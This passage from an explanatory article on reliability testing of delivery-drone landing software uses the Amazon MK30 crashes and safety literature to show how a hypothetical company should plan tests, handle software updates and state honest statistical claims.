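In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at a test range in Oregon during tests of a software upgrade. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident record, gives the probable cause of one crash as an incorrect altitude indication from a recent software update. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the software falsely detected landings and cut the drones' motors at 217 and 183 feet.

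Accounts of the cause differ on the role of rain. Claims Journal reports that the update made the sensors more easily confused by rain, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The previous model had switches that confirmed contact with the ground. Three people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes, but Amazon called that reporting misleading.

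The two crashes were four minutes apart. A faulty update can affect every drone that receives it, so the invented company installs version 2 on one drone first.

The company also has to decide whether any of version 1's landings can count towards version 2. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes this as probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because nobody can explain their behaviour well enough to show what an update leaves unchanged. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* summarises research, some of which reuses evidence from earlier operation by assuming that the change was an improvement. After an altitude update, the company still needs to find out whether that assumption is true.

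Version 2 therefore flies behind fences for another 4,742 landings, while version 1 stays in service with the old sensor software. To limit the chance of a false approval to 5% for the two versions together, the company would have had to plan 5,570 landings for each from the start. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency similarly commented on the MK27-2 criteria that tests with many flight hours limit later changes to a design. The FAA replied that it was developing procedures for such changes.

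### What the report has to contain

An outsider can't check a claim from a percentage alone, as two examples from Kress-Gazit and colleagues show. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip over the empty cup, and disagreed about whether it had succeeded. In another test, a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, but in 0 of 8 after someone reorganised the laboratory, even though the researchers had matched the shirt's starting positions.

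The company's report on version 1 should include:

- the exact versions of the controller, sensors and supporting software
- the definition of failure, who wrote it and who scored the landings
- the pads, weather and times of day, how the company chose them, and how they compare with the training conditions
- the dated plan, with the number of landings, the failures allowed and the stopping rule
- the number of landings and failures, with every excluded landing and the reason for excluding it
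- a description of each failure and of any common near misses
- the dates, and which drone and pad each landing used, so that readers can look for shared causes
- the upper bound, its confidence level and the method used to calculate it
- every other version or candidate tested, with its results
- simulated results, separately from physical ones
- any changes since the test, to the drone or to the conditions.

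Abuelsamen advises reporting only one upper bound, either the kind for a fixed-length test or the kind that allows early stopping, whichever suits the test. Once a drone begins its reliability tests, the FAA requires the test report to include all its flights.

Testing only 20 pads also limits the claim. Abuelsamen notes that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts, and the same applies to landing pads. Even if the company had picked the 20 pads at random from all possible sites and found no problem with any of them, up to 13.9% of other pads could still be unsuitable.

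Version 1 landed safely in 99.98% of its test landings, but "99.98% safe" would present one test result as the long-run rate and leave out the conditions. A more accurate statement would be:

"In a test planned in advance, version 1 of the landing controller failed once in 4,742 landings. The landings took place on 20 fenced clinic pads between 2 March and 18 April, in daylight, without rain and in winds up to 8 metres per second. If the landings were independent, this supports a failure probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per landing, at 95% confidence, for this version in these conditions."
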